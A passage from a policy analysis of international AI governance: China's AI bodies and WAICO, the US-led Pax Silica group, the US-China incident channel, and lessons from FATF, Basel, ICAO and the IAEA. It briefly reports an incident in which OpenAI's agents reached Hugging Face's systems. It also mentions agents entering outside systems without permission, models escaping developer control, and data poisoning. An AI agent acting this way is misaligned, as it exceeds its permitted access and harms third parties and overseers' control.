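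But Chinese membership helps only if Beijing is willing to delay a dangerous release. The government could add a safety test to the registration it already requires before launch. In 2025, however, Singer and colleagues found that the government's immediate priority was to promote innovation for economic growth, and that CnAISDA's international work had not yet led to rigorous safety evaluations of frontier models in China.

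### Rival groups

Excluded countries can also set up their own organisations. On 16 July 2026, a month after the Évian lunch, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be headquartered there. It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance and tries to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua's list of aims does not include testing models or policing developers.

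Reports differ on how many countries joined, but Xinhua's figure of 29 founding members, including China, is probably right. China Economic Review's *An AI alliance* (2026) reports that China persuaded Russia and 28 other countries to join, which would make 30 with China. Arab48's *29 دولة تؤسس منظمة دولية للتعاون في الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian states. These add up to 28, so China would be the 29th if Arab48 left it out of the Asian total.

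WAICO offers developing countries more than a seat. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for them, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security to cover AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and said at the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

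China first proposed WAICO in July 2025, nearly a year before Évian (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), so exclusion is unlikely to be the whole explanation for it. Beijing might have founded it anyway to win influence in developing countries. Still, inviting China to join a US-led body might make WAICO less attractive as a place to write competing safety standards.

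The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. It began in December 2025, when American officials signed a founding declaration with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. On 15 November 2026, ten participants adopted the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign also within days.

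The signatories promised to protect the ports, power supplies and networks on which AI depends, as well as technologies whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. A source told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text does not single out China, and the State Department has said that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. But when asked about the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

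Pax Silica's membership would be an odd starting point for a standards body, because a founder who wanted the best testers would choose different members from one who wanted to protect chips. Only six of the ten signatories belong to the international network of government institutes that compares methods for testing AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed without belonging to that network, while Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union belong to it but were not among the first signatories.

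### China's weight in ISO and the IEC

An allied body would not end China's influence on AI standards, because China already works inside ISO and the IEC. China's market regulator said on 24 November that the country was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards and had registered nearly 400 experts in the two organisations' AI work (王 and 曹, 2026, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, Chinese state television). Those registrations include 155 on SC 42, the organisations' joint AI committee, enough to cover all its working groups. China is also leading 49 standards for particular industries, such as manufacturing.

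One of the Chinese-led drafts covers risks from generative AI, including deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The regulator calls the draft the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

These numbers are better evidence of China's effort than of its control. The regulator compiled them itself and gave no figures for other countries, so nobody can work out China's share from them. A country that leads a project organises the drafting but still needs other members' votes. Wong and Fedasiuk report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with ISO and the IEC in 2025, across all subjects, and that observers disagree about whether such volume reflects skill or a wish to inflate the count. Still, experts who attend every working group can shape a text long before the vote, especially when the leading American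 AI developers are mostly absent.

This matters for the route Fort suggested, in which a small group writes a standard and submits it to SC 42. Chinese experts would see it then and could ask for changes. The allies would have a head start, but if they wanted the legal advantages of an international standard, they would still have to persuade a committee on which China is active.

### An allied body with a line to Beijing

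A founder could also leave China out and rely on direct US-China talks for matters that concern both countries. These talks would not duplicate any existing arrangement, since none brings American and Chinese testers of frontier models together.

| Arrangement | Members | China's position | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | 10 | Outside | Comparing test methods |
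| San Francisco Declaration | 10 at first | Outside | Protecting technology and supply chains |
| WAICO | 29 | Founder and host | Cooperation, development and governance |
| SC 42 | 45 participating | Member | Formal AI standards |
| US–China dialogue | 2 | Equal party | Risks and incident alerts |

On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents.

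The Chinese government announced the same two measures in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two texts side by side. Beijing called the first measure the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November, whereas the White House had said "by November".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue a broader agenda, including how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). That agenda overlaps with the work of a standards body. However, a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow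 an alert. Sources told Reuters, as VOA relayed, that the channel was not yet operational and that the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments have not explained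 how they would monitor it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what they would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In early December the two leaders were days from their fourth meeting of the year, as The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported. So far the talks have produced promises and regular contact, but no shared test and no published rule for releasing a model.

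An alert channel still suits the two countries better than a joint testing programme, because it requires them to reveal less. Fort likewise thought that plans for responding to incidents were among the standards that would gain most from China's participation. For the channel to work, the governments need to agree on what they must report. They might require an alert when an AI agent enters outside computer systems without permission, or when someone steals the weights of a frontier model.

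The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, shows why the wording of a warning rule matters. The developer and the victim were both American, so a rule that covered only harm to the other country would not have required a warning to China, even though Chinese developers could have learned from the failure. A broader rule would have required a warning, but that warning would have revealed a weakness in an American laboratory to a rival before anyone had fixed it.

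The allied body could partly fill this gap by drafting definitions of an incident for the United States to take to Beijing. China might reject a text it had no part in writing. Even if China accepted one, the arrangement would do little to improve tests inside Chinese laboratories and would depend heavily on the two presidents' relationship, which is good at present.

### Countries outside the two-power talks

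Other countries have reason to fear that the United States and China will settle the rules between them. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argues this from India's point of view. It compares the new channel between the two governments with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The United States and China could agree on one in private and later present it to everyone else as settled. Their channel also would not verify what developers do or inform the other 191 UN members.

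The 22 leaders who called in September for a global body had a similar concern, and they wanted governments to report serious incidents to one another. But India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not join that call, and all four signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later. India has also stayed out of WAICO, which The Tribune attributes to mutual distrust with China. India's government has argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. A closed allied body could freeze that gap as easily as a deal between two powers, and India may prefer to take part in several groups.

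Defenders of the two-power talks can reply that a small negotiation is faster, and that a global body without the United States and China would have little influence over the leading developers. The Tribune accepts that the talks may reduce the risk of miscalculation between the two countries. It advises India to use its position as a market both countries want, and to press for a say in what counts as an "incident" or a dangerous "capability threshold" before the two governments settle the terms.

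The founders of an allied body could publish draft definitions for comment from any country, including China. They could also ask the United States to pass on a short notice of each alert, without technical details, to all members and to governments whose networks might be at risk. The United States and China may resist this, since each will report its failures more readily if it expects the other to keep them private.

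## What bodies in finance, aviation and nuclear exports show

The G7 governments that met the AI executives at Évian set up a standards body in 1989, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. Three older bodies faced many of the same choices. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets how much capital banks should hold against losses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety rules for airlines and airports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agrees on the conditions under which its members sell nuclear equipment. Governments follow much of what these four bodies publish, even though none of them can fine a government or rewrite its laws.

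| | FATF | Basel Committee | ICAO | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The G7, in 1989, with the European Commission and eight more countries | Central bank governors of the G10 group of rich countries, in 1974 | 52 states that signed the Chicago Convention of 1944 | Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, in 1975 |
| Outsiders at first | Developing countries, offshore centres, the Soviet Union and China | Nearly everyone beyond the main financial centres | The Soviet Union, by its own choice; Germany and Japan | India; most countries that buy nuclear equipment |
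| Growth | 40 members, with regional bodies that reach about 200 jurisdictions | 28 jurisdictions, after enlargements in 2009 and 2014 | 193 states | 48 governments |
| Legal force of its rules | None until national law adopts them | None until national law adopts them | Binding, but a state may notify a difference | None; each government applies them through its export controls |
| Pressure to comply | Public lists that make banks wary | Published grades | Audits, and other states' power to keep airlines out | Pressure from other members |

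### Who joined at the start, and who came later

*Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF's 30th-anniversary history, records that the body's 16 founding members agreed on 40 Recommendations within a year and began monitoring one another in 1991. Under the Recommendations, governments should, for example, make banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

FATF's rules then spread far beyond its membership. It now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. But nine regional bodies apply the same Recommendations, and the network covered 205 jurisdictions by 2019. Most of those governments have no seat of their own at the meeting where FATF decides the rules.

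FATF also put pressure on outsiders. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia. Russia passed new laws, left the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. A Russian official led FATF ten years later, and a Chinese official did so in 2019–20. In Nordhaus's climate club, an outsider can escape the penalty by joining, and Russia did almost exactly that.

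The Basel Committee stayed small for decades. The G10 central bank governors founded it in 1974, months after Herstatt, a West German bank, collapsed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The committee admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009, after a crisis that began in banks in the founders' own countries. By then more than 100 countries had adopted its first capital standard, and most of them had no say in writing it.

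ICAO invited almost every country at the start except the wartime enemies. The Soviet Union accepted its invitation to the Chicago conference but withdrew shortly before the opening because countries such as Spain and Portugal would be there. It joined ICAO on the existing terms in 1970, two years after its airline, Aeroflot, began flying to New York. By then ICAO had written the world's air safety rules for 26 years without one of the two superpowers.

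The nuclear exporters needed the Soviet Union from the start. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. Soviet absence would have endangered other countries more than it did in aviation. A badly maintained Soviet airliner on a domestic route mostly endangered Soviet passengers, but a careless Soviet reactor sale could have given a third country a bomb, however strict the Americans were about their own exports.

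A frontier model that anyone can download is more like a nuclear reactor than an airliner, which is an argument for including China as a member early. But the Soviet Union and the United States wanted the same thing from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that nuclear bodies are easier to govern because the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping others from getting the bomb. They think powerful states' interests diverge more on AI, although all of those states would like to keep dangerous models away from small groups.

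### Rules that bind through national law

ICAO's standards come closest to being law. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a government that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of how its practice differs. A state can therefore opt out of one standard without leaving the organisation or blocking the standard for everyone else. In an AI body, a country whose secrecy laws prevented it from reporting a certain kind of incident could declare this, and the other members would know not to expect those reports. This works only if states report their practice honestly, and in 1999 ICAO began mandatory audits of how well they supervise aviation.

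The Financial Crime Academy's *Financial Action Task Force or FATF* explains that FATF's Recommendations have no legal force, even for members, until a government writes them into its own law. But every member promises to adopt them and to let the other members evaluate the result. Under the Basel Committee's charter, its decisions also have no legal force, but members commit to carrying them out.

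How quickly members keep such a promise depends on what other pressures they face. The Basel Committee completed a major revision of its capital rules in December 2017 and asked members to apply it from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The European Union applied most of the package in January 2025, and Britain postponed it to January 2027. American regulators published their proposal in July 2023, after the deadline, and began rewriting it the next year when banks objected. Their delay gave other members a reason to wait, and the EU then put off its rules on trading risk, partly so that European banks would not face them before American ones.

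The committee also publishes compliance grades. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because European law exempted some derivatives deals from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption when it rewrote its rules a decade later.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published two weeks after Évian, recommends that the G7 accept the executives' proposal for a US-led standards body on two conditions. Governments and civil society must take part alongside the companies, and the framework must be enforceable, because "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The paper cites FATF and the Basel Committee as precedents because neither body's standards were voluntary in practice.

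The article wrongly says that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee dates from 1974, and the crisis produced Basel III, a new set of capital rules. The error makes the precedent look easier to repeat than it is. Governments responding to the crisis already had a committee with decades of practice and a capital standard that most of the world used, while the founders of an AI body would have neither.

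FATF supports Brookings's argument better than Basel does, because Basel's regulators enforced capital rules on banks but nobody could make the regulators adopt those rules on time. Both precedents suggest that enforceable standards do not require a treaty, provided that national authorities are willing to act. However, the scope Brookings proposes may be too broad. It wants the standards to cover competition, innovation and access to computing power as well as the technical matters that interest the companies. FATF began with drug money and added terrorist financing only in 2001, after a decade of evaluations.

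### How other countries apply the pressure

In aviation, the pressure comes from governments that control access to their own airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator fails. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the agency restored the country's rating in September 2023. According to Trager and colleagues, China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the licences meet ICAO's minimum standards.

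Trager and colleagues count 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers have grown many thousandfold since ICAO's founding. Much of the improvement must come from better engines, radar and pilot training, some of which would have spread without an international body. Still, a country that wants its airlines to fly abroad has a clear reason to supervise them.

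Experts from other countries visit a country to check its laws against the 40 Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and judge whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as successful prosecutions. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them may go on the grey list. A country that does not cooperate may go on the blacklist, and FATF then asks all governments to take countermeasures against it.

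The grey list itself imposes no restrictions. But a New York bank with clients in a grey-listed country has to do more checks, and its own regulator may fine it for missing a suspicious payment. The bank may decide that these clients are not worth the trouble. Investors may also treat the list as a sign of risk.

### What grey-listing costs a country

Countries with weak financial controls often have other problems, so a fall in investment after grey-listing does not prove that the listing caused it. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from the effects of those other problems. They collected quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, but gaps in the data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

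Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might explain changes in investment, including exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and combinations of these. An ordinary regression cannot handle so many, so they used lasso, a technique that chooses the coefficients β that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λΣ|*β<sub>j</sub>*|. The penalty pushes the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. They ran lasso once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict grey-listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, controlling for every variable that either run had selected.

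Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP (95% confidence interval: about 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, that is $760 million less foreign money. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6% of GDP.

The size of the effect is uncertain. That estimate covers the three quarters on each side of the announcement, and it drops to 4.8% with a window of one quarter on each side. Only about 0.7% of the observations came from grey-listing episodes. Kida and Paetzold also review several earlier studies that found little or no effect.

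A later study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same example. Because banks often react while an evaluation is still under way, Lagarda and Verastegui also compared flows immediately before and after FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflow returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

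Even the lower estimates are large enough to explain why governments change their laws to get off the list. By 2022, 76% of countries complied with the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, according to FATF figures that Trager and colleagues cite. But neither study of grey-listing measures whether money laundering fell. According to research that Lagarda and Verastegui discuss, listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance, in which they pass the laws without changing much in practice. An AI body could have the same problem if it counted new laws without inspecting laboratories.

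### Powerful states face less pressure

Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing countries, in economies open to trade, and in those that let capital move freely. Grey-listing is less of a threat to rich countries. FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States gave it the lowest grade for transparency about who really owns companies, yet FATF did not grey-list it. Even if it had, few banks could have stopped dealing in dollars. FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never one whose currency the rest of the world depends on.

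In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a powerful state got the rule changed. Countries had formed the group in response to India's nuclear test, and since 1992 its members had agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to most countries without international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty that limits them, refused such inspections. In 2008 the United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology and persuaded the other members to exempt India, which required unanimous agreement. When India applied for membership in 2016, China used the same consensus rule to keep it out.

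Consensus can also keep a body's rules out of date. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses, decide by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the list of controlled goods (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A list of AI chips would need updating more often than a list of reactor parts, which can go a few years without revision, because it would otherwise soon omit the best chips.

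FATF did act against one powerful member, Russia, but over the invasion of Ukraine rather than a failed evaluation. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, it barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from setting standards. On the invasion's first anniversary it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any member, according to Debevoise's *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023). FATF (2023) strongly condemned the war in its announcement. Russia lost its influence in FATF but still had to apply the Recommendations and kept its place in the regional body for Eurasia.

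An AI body should probably separate rights from duties in the same way. The reason for the suspension is a more awkward precedent, because Beijing could fear losing its vote over Taiwan even if its developers passed every safety test. A charter that allowed suspension only for breaches of the body's own standards would reassure China, but it would leave the other members with no way to respond if they no longer wanted to work with a government at war.

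### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues base their proposal for AI mainly on FATF, ICAO and the UN's shipping agency. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. Each country's own regulator would normally inspect the developers, and the organisation would check whether the country had adopted suitable laws and could enforce them.

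Keeping foreign inspectors out of the laboratories protects commercial and military secrets, which should make the scheme easier for the United States and China to accept. Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but their own governments would still impose any penalties.

Certification matters because members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other things developers need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for chips alone, in which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import them.

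Punishing a state usually requires others to agree on sanctions and bear the cost, which each would rather leave to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that every certified country already has them in its law. The penalty would then apply by default when a country failed, and members would have to act together to stop it. However, a strict agreement is harder to launch, and if an important market left, others might follow until only a weaker version survived.

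The minimum standards could require licences for training and releasing large models, for the companies that train them and for big data centres. The proposal gives as examples models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. By Belfield's figure, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months before the proposal appeared, took about 20 times as many calculations as the model threshold. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold, but an auditor would need to know which version a country's law had to match.

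National laws also vary widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define which general-purpose models their rules cover. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. The rules address much the same subjects, so certification may still be possible, but auditors would have to judge results, as FATF does with its 11 outcomes, rather than just compare clauses.

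### One failed audit

Suppose a country has one frontier developer, two large data centres and a licensing law that matches the international standard word for word. The auditors confirm in a morning that the law complies, then ask for the regulator's records. The regulator has six employees, none of whom has visited either data centre. The developer released its latest model before the outside evaluation its licence required, and the regulator did nothing.

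The auditors report that the country has adequate rules but does not enforce them. The organisation gives the government a year to fix this and offers help. Trager and colleagues describe a similar case from ICAO, in which experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to Kyrgyzstan to train staff after a 2016 audit. The AI regulator could borrow engineers in the same way, or the government could hand the monitoring to the organisation.

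Suppose the government does neither, because the developer is popular and employs many people. At the end of the year the organisation withdraws the country's certificate, and the members' trade laws take effect without another vote. Chip makers in certified countries cancel deliveries to both data centres. A hospital abroad can no longer buy diagnostic software built on the developer's model, and the software company must switch models or lose the sale.

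The developer now has a reason to demand the regulation it used to resist. It might press the government to hire inspectors, or move its work to a certified country, where a functioning regulator would supervise it. Or it might sell to other uncertified countries and buy its chips from a producer outside the agreement. Whether the audit makes anyone safer depends on how much that last option is worth, which depends on how many of the large markets and chip producers have joined.

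### Where the comparison with finance breaks

The penalty on chips could be stronger in one respect than the nuclear exporters' controls. Belfield notes that each civilian good the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers for its possible use in weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. A buyer refused by one of those companies has few alternatives. That advantage shrinks as China builds its own chip industry, and it was never very useful against China itself.

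Losing access to banks has a quicker effect than losing access to chips, though. A country's companies need foreign payments every day, so the loss of a bank hurts them within weeks. A developer that cannot buy new chips still has its old ones, and can go on running and improving the model that caused the problem. In the invented case, the audit would hurt the developer's next model more than its current one. If the developer were already close to a dangerous capability, the penalty might come too late.

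Banks also know a lot about the payments they handle, including where the money is going. Software doesn't pass through customs, and Trager and colleagues concede that it would be harder to control than physical goods. The hospital may not know which model its diagnostic software uses. If the model has open weights, a company elsewhere can modify it and sell it under another name. Members would need to be able to trace a model through a product's supply chain before they could enforce the ban on imports.

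Banks do much of FATF's enforcement without being required to, because a large bank loses little profit when it drops clients in a small country. A chip maker that drops a large data centre loses a lot of money, and no regulator will fine it for keeping the customer unless a law forbids the sale. An AI body therefore could not rely on companies to exceed their legal duties as banks do. This has one benefit, because cautious banks also cut off honest businesses in countries on FATF's grey list, and chip makers would have less reason to do the same.

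The hardest problem is that trade penalties work least well against large countries. FATF's list works best on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them, but most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. If the United States failed an audit, its allies would have to stop buying products built on American models. Losing access to two of Anthropic's models in June alarmed those allies, so they are unlikely to impose a wider ban on themselves. Trade penalties could stop smaller countries from becoming refuges for careless developers, but the largest powers would have to accept the standards for reasons of their own.

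A government can start using part of this system without waiting for an international organisation. The FAA decides for itself which foreign regulators are good enough, and the EU or the United States could do the same for AI by refusing models from countries whose regulators fail an assessment. But the FAA measures foreign regulators against standards that nearly every country has accepted. Until governments agree on comparable standards for frontier AI, any country that fails such an assessment can dismiss it as protectionism.

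## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, where they measure the uranium and plutonium and compare the results with the operator's records. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this power in mind. Most countries first took on a duty to accept full inspections 13 years after the agency was founded. Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories and judge each country's regulator instead.

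### From eight drafters to 81

The Baruch Plan, an earlier American proposal from 1946, went much further. It would have given an international organisation control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

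In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed something more modest, an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The United States negotiated a draft of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, with Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the agency unless the nuclear powers promised not to use their weapons. It later dropped this condition, and in early 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight countries in Washington to revise the draft. That autumn 81 countries debated the text at the United Nations and approved it unanimously. It took effect in July 1957.

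The IAEA's founders started with a small group of friendly countries, as many proposals for AI do, but they brought in the Soviet Union, their main rival, before the Statute was final. The Soviet Union could accept it partly because it required so little of a country with its own nuclear industry. India objected to this in 1956, arguing that inspections would fall on poor countries that needed outside help, while the countries with bombs escaped them.

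### How the agency works

The agency had 178 member countries in 2024. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. According to Wasil and colleagues, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 from across the world's regions for two-year terms. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no country has a veto. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI body could likewise reserve seats for the countries that lead in AI.

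The IAEA's Statute obliges members to accept very little inspection. The agency may check material and equipment that it has supplied, and may check other material and equipment if the country asks. India and Pakistan are both members and have nuclear weapons, yet they open only some of their plants to inspectors.

The broader duty comes from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in force since 1970. A country that joins it without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting) on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It then signs a binding safeguards agreement with the agency, which sets out what the country must report and where inspectors may go. The treaty exempts the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Without a treaty like the NPT, a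 body modeled on the agency's Statute could send its inspectors to few places.

Proposals for AI also tend to confuse safeguards with safety. The agency publishes safety standards on subjects such as reactor design and radioactive waste, but these are only advisory, except in projects the agency assists. If an inspector finds all of a plant's plutonium in place but notices that the cooling pumps are in poor repair, the safeguards agreement gives the agency no power to close the plant. Belfield blurs this distinction by writing that the IAEA monitors the safety and security of power plants to check compliance with "agreed-upon safeguards". Testing whether an AI model might escape its developer's control is more like inspecting the pumps than weighing the plutonium, so founders who want such tests to be compulsory are asking for more than the IAEA can do.

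Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors look mainly at what a country declares, so they can miss what it hides. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site whose reactors they visited regularly. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. It must also let inspectors visit other locations at short notice and take samples that can reveal traces of nuclear material. About 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but the NPT does not oblige them to.

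If the Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of material the agency supplied, but this would hardly affect a country with its own nuclear industry. Wasil and colleagues write that the agency cannot act directly, which is nearly right.

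### Counting plutonium

Inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the loss of such an amount within one month if the material is fresh, because a country could turn it into bomb parts in days or weeks. For material in used reactor fuel, which takes longer to extract, the goal is three months.

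Imagine a factory that begins the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left, but inspectors measure 96 kg.

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 100 + 40 − 35 − 96 = 9 kg

More than one significant quantity of plutonium is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, somebody may have measured it wrongly, or the government may have taken it for a bomb. The inspectors have about a month to find out which.

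Measurement errors make it harder to detect missing plutonium at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the annual figure could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, that is about 42 kg of uranium (25 ÷ 0.6). The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had about 441 kg enriched to as much as 60%, or more than ten significant quantities.

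### Iran since June 2025

An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear work and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept to the terms at first, as the agency confirmed, but complied less as American sanctions tightened. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

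On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against but could not block the decision. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but they had not seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium for five months. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within one month.

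UN sanctions on Iran returned in late September 2025 through an unusual clause in the 2015 deal. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this clause a veto could only block the vote to keep them lifted. Russia and China failed to win a delay and then refused to recognise the sanctions, so the clause got around the veto but did not make every country comply.

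The agency did give governments good information about Iran's declared sites for years, including a figure for the uranium stock just before the attack. But inspectors need a country's consent to keep working, and the bombing gave Iran a reason to withdraw it. The same problem could arise under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal Hatz reviews in which rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI facilities. A country attacked in this way would probably expel any foreign inspectors from its data centres.

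### What AI inspectors would count

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would write standards for frontier AI, monitor whether individual companies and data centres comply, and help spread the technology's benefits. It might eventually inspect those companies and data centres itself.

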